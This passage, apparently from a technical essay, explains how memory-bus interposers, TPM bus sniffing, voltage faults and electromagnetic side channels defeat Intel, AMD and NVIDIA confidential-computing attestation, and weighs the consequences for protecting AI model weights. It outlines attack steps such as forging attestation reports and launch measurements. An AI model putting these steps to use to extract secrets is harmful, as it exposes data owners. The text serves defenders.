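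All SGX and TDX attestation on an Intel machine depends on an Intel-certified key held by one protected program. Chuang and colleagues recovered this key by watching a single signing operation. The machine was fully up to date, so Intel's verification software gave it the highest trust rating. With the key, they could sign a report for any software, including software running outside a TEE.

Chuang and colleagues also defeated GPU attestation. A client normally relies on the confidential VM to check the GPU attached to it. They forged the VM's report and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model and a notebook server without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

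AMD's design avoids part of the problem because the key that signs its reports isn't in main memory. But an interposer can still expose a VM's own secrets. On a Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though the library's code was constant-time.

For an AI company, forged attestation is probably worse than stolen memory, because an attacker can forge a report using their own server, while reading the prompts in a particular VM requires physical access to the server that runs it. A key broker that accepts any up-to-date Intel report would accept the forged one and send the attacker the key that decrypts the model weights.

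### DDRop and Intel's two integrity modes

DDRop exploits the lack of freshness protection. Its interposer makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow memory down, which an operator might notice, but this one runs at full speed. The attacker must control the server's host software and visit the server once, after which the rest of the attack runs from software.

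The most damaging use targets page tables, which translate a VM's addresses into physical locations. TDX encrypts these tables and lets only Intel's trusted firmware change them. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first fills the memory with blank entries. De Meulemeester and colleagues dropped those writes, so data they had left there earlier stayed in place and decrypted into entries of their choice. This step worked every time and let their own VM reach any physical address in the machine.

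The attacker's next options depend on how the server's owner has configured TDX. In the default mode, logical integrity, the processor tracks which memory belongs to a protected VM but does not check its contents cryptographically. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds this check using each VM's key.

| Goal | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
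| Read another VM's memory | Works | Not demonstrated |
| Turn on debug mode in another VM | Works in about half of attempts | Not demonstrated, and the mode blocks tampering across keys |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own VM | Works | Works |

Debug mode lets the host read a VM's memory in plaintext. The setting is a single bit in a record encrypted with a key the attacker doesn't have, so anything the attacker writes there decrypts into random noise. The bit comes out as "on" half the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

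1 − (1/2)^n

That gives a 50% chance of success after one attempt, 87.5% after three, 96.9% after five and 99.9% after ten. The attacker needs two attempts on average. The formula assumes that the attacker writes different data each time, since the same data would decrypt to the same noise, and that a failed attempt doesn't crash the VM. After copying the memory, De Meulemeester and colleagues restored the original data, and the victim VM kept running with its attestation status unchanged.

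An attacker can forge a measurement without guessing. They start a VM with a back door and overwrite its recorded measurement with that of an approved image. The change passes the cryptographic integrity check because the record is encrypted with the key of the attacker's own VM. Intel's firmware then produces a valid report for the false measurement. Unlike in TEE.fail, the attacker never learns a signing key, so they have to keep using the altered server to forge more reports.

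The researchers say DDRop also interferes with protected VMs on AMD's SEV-SNP, but their attestation forgery is for TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The $159 excludes assembly and the research behind the design, but the team has published the design and the attack code, so a later attacker wouldn't have to repeat that research.

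### Getting secrets out of a TPM

A discrete TPM also connects to the processor over exposed wires. When it unseals a secret, such as a disk key or the 32-byte key for a model's weights, it sends the secret over these wires in plaintext unless the software requests encryption. Denis Andzakovic of Pulse Security read BitLocker keys from this connection in 2019. In 2024, a researcher known as stacksmashing did the same on a Lenovo laptop in 43 seconds, using hardware that cost under $10.

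Listening on the TPM's wires reveals only what the TPM sends out, so it doesn't expose an agent's non-exportable signing key. But an attacker who can also control the wires may be able to reset the TPM while the processor keeps running, then send it the measurements of a clean boot. The PCRs will then hold the expected values even though the machine is running the attacker's software. The attacker can unseal secrets tied to those values, or use a signing key that requires only those values.

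A firmware TPM has no such wires, but it depends on the processor's security. In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues briefly disturbed the voltage supply of AMD processors to make the built-in security processor run their code. With two to three hours of physical access, they recovered the TPM's entire internal state. This is much worse than reading a secret from the wires, because the state includes non-exportable keys and the attacker can decrypt it without using the TPM, bypassing PCR conditions and limits on password guesses.

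An attacker can also measure the weak radio signals that a chip gives off as it computes. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab described such an attack on Infineon chips in *EUCLEAK* (2024). To make an ECDSA signature, a chip has to compute the inverse of the secret number k, and Infineon's code took a varying amount of time to do so. The variation was too small to see from outside, but a probe held close to the chip could measure it. With about €11,000 of equipment and a few minutes of measurements, Roche recovered the private key from a YubiKey, a small login device. He found the same flaw in Infineon's TPMs. The code had been through about 80 high-level security certifications over 14 years.

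| Attack | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to a discrete TPM | An encrypted session between the software and the TPM, or a PIN at startup | Tying the secret to PCR values |
| Resetting a discrete TPM | A PIN or password that the attacker doesn't know, or a firmware TPM | An encrypted session |
| Voltage faults in a firmware TPM | A strong passphrase needed to decrypt the data itself, or keeping strangers away from the machine | PCR conditions, or a short PIN that the attacker can guess |
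| Radio signals from Infineon chips | Corrected firmware, or an RSA key in place of an elliptic-curve one | A certificate for the old code |

Linux has supported encrypted sessions for the kernel's own TPM traffic since version 6.10. The software has to know the real TPM's public key in advance, or an active attacker could impersonate the TPM. A PIN works well for a laptop but not for a model server that has to restart unattended. Such a server can get its secrets from a remote broker instead, though the attestation that protects the broker has its own physical weaknesses.

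These attacks complicate the choice of TPM for a robot or roadside controller. A firmware TPM prevents the cheapest attack, which is tapping the wires of a discrete TPM, but an attacker who steals the device and has a few hours with it may get more from the firmware TPM than from those wires. The owner should give every device its own keys, so that an attacker who takes one apart doesn't gain control of the rest.

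### Whether physical attacks count as failures

Intel and AMD don't treat the memory attacks as flaws in their products. Intel (2025) says it had already excluded them in a 2021 document. It says its server encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or freshness protection, against an attacker with physical access. It therefore didn't plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

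The researchers reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that force an operator to grant access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the usual understanding of a TEE, that it separates whoever runs the chip from whoever controls the data. The person running the chip can defeat that separation with a $159 circuit, which would surprise a customer who had read such a description.

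*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that none of the chipmakers prominently disclose that their protections exclude physical attacks, and that they and many of their customers promote TEEs for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat. It also counts more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false. Moore, a security veteran quoted in the article, is surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access when "it's the entire point".

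The vendors have a reasonable case on the narrow question, because they published the limits before the attacks and blocking the host's software still removes the easiest ways for an administrator to read customers' data. The Ritual engineer's essay points out that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric access control and six layers of physical security. Bringing in an interposer would probably involve several people, any of whom might report it. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that removing the host from the list of trusted parties is a bad goal. Glaze thinks the technology is useful because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

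Vendors can sometimes mitigate attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model. AMD still released mitigations in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. It could do so because that weakness was in firmware, whereas the memory encryption is built into the processor's circuits.

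Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "operator" for people with very different access. A confidential VM still gives some protection against a remote administrator, who can't install an interposer without physical access, but it gives little against the owner of the building. Licensing an AI company's encrypted weights to a customer with its own data centre is therefore one of the worst uses of current TEEs, because the customer has unlimited time alone with the machine and the weights could be worth far more than the equipment.

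### Checking who has the processor

If nobody can fix the memory encryption in existing processors, a verifier can at least ask who controls the machine. An ordinary attestation report leaves this out. The Ritual engineer's essay compares what the main providers add:

| Service | Does the attestation show who runs the machine? |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud confidential VM | No |
| Microsoft Azure confidential VM | Yes, through a Microsoft certificate for the VM's virtual TPM |
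| Amazon Nitro Enclaves | Yes, Amazon signs the whole report, but the isolation depends on trusting Amazon |
| Whole servers rented from smaller hosts such as OVH | No |

Google publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs start with, so anyone could run that firmware on a server at home and get an attestation report that looks like one from Google's data centre. When the essay appeared, Google was reportedly working on a way to link reports to its own machines.

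A more general method uses the unique identifier in each processor. The organisation that runs the servers signs a certificate for each identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation report has one. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, works only with Intel's TEEs. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies them, but this key doesn't seem to be available to other organisations. *TEE Anchor* covers Intel, AMD and Arm, and any organisation can use it. In its developers' tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines.

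This helps against TEE.fail. Intel's certificate ties a stolen key to the processor it came from, so reports forged with the key carry that processor's identifier. If the attacker bought the server online, its identifier won't be on the list, and the broker will refuse to send the weights. The same applies to measurements forged with DDRop on the attacker's own machine.

A list doesn't protect against an attacker who reaches a machine on it. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers inside the organisation and hardware altered before delivery. A company can reduce the second risk on Intel servers by factory-resetting each machine before registering it. The reset gives the machine a new identity, so a key extracted earlier won't match the new registration.

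Other schemes try to avoid relying on a single organisation. Proof of Cloud keeps a shared registry in which human witnesses confirm that a particular provider holds a processor. This is stronger evidence, but someone has to verify every processor, in person or otherwise. Another proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, ties the TEE's report to a TPM in the same machine. A physical TPM took about 550 milliseconds to produce a signed statement in its developers' tests, and the scheme is also subject to any weaknesses in the TPM.

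The number of machines matters too. Suppose a company sends the same weight key to 50 servers, and each has an independent 1% chance that someone will physically compromise it. The chance that the key leaks from at least one is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

Spreading the servers among more operators doesn't reduce this risk unless the new operators are more careful. It can help the company detect wrong answers by running the same request in two places and comparing the results, but each additional operator that holds a secret could lose it. The broker should therefore send the key to as few machines as the service needs.

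### Revoking exposed keys

Once a vendor learns that someone has extracted a machine's attestation key, it can revoke the key, and verifiers that check the revocation list will reject the machine's reports. But an attacker who used an interposer for an hour and then removed it may leave no evidence of the theft. A broker's log might show one processor requesting keys from two networks at once, though a careful attacker could avoid that.

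The vendor may also take time to act. With *TEE Anchor*, the organisation can withdraw its own certificate for the machine without waiting. Checking for revoked certificates added less than a millisecond, but verifiers that don't fetch the latest revocation list will keep accepting the machine.

Giving the machine a new key is a weaker remedy. The memory encryption is still deterministic, so the operator has to secure the building first, or anyone who still has physical access can extract the new key too. On AMD's Milan processors, a new key doesn't help if someone has extracted the chip's seed with the software attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, so verifiers have to reject that chip permanently.

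Revocation also can't recover a secret that has already leaked. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret Network by taking a node's private key directly from its protected memory and using it to obtain the network's master key, with no need for a forged report. If a broker has sent a weight key to a compromised machine, the company should assume that someone has the weights.

### What a hardware fix would require

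A single change to the encryption formula could address both weaknesses:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, counter, data)

The processor would raise the counter at every write. Writing the same data again would then produce a different ciphertext, so the attacker's four-entry table would be useless. If the processor also stored a check value for the data and counter, it could detect a dropped write, because the old data wouldn't match the latest count.

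The counters are hard to store securely. If each 64-byte block of memory had an eight-byte counter, the counters for a terabyte of memory would take up 128 gigabytes. They wouldn't fit inside the processor, so they would have to go in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replace them with old ones. The usual solution is a tree in which each group of eight counters gets a counter of its own, and so on up to a single one that stays inside the processor. Protecting 512 megabytes takes about eight levels, and a terabyte takes about 12. The processor can cache recently used counters, but a model server that reads through hundreds of gigabytes of weights would often need counters that aren't in the cache.

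Cryptographic integrity is the closest option to freshness protection on Intel servers today. Intel recommends it against attacks that use duplicate addresses, such as Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues' results suggest that it is worth turning on to protect VMs from one another, but it doesn't restore freshness and can't stop a forged launch measurement. Software can also hide some repeated values by mixing them with random numbers before storing them, which is practical for a small cryptographic library but less practical for a whole model server.

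Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption with a processor update, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for new hardware isn't realistic as of 2026. A company that wants to license its weights now could require the customer to run them in a third party's data centre, and have the broker accept only the processors registered there. The customer could still use the model, but would need the data centre's help to attach anything to the server.
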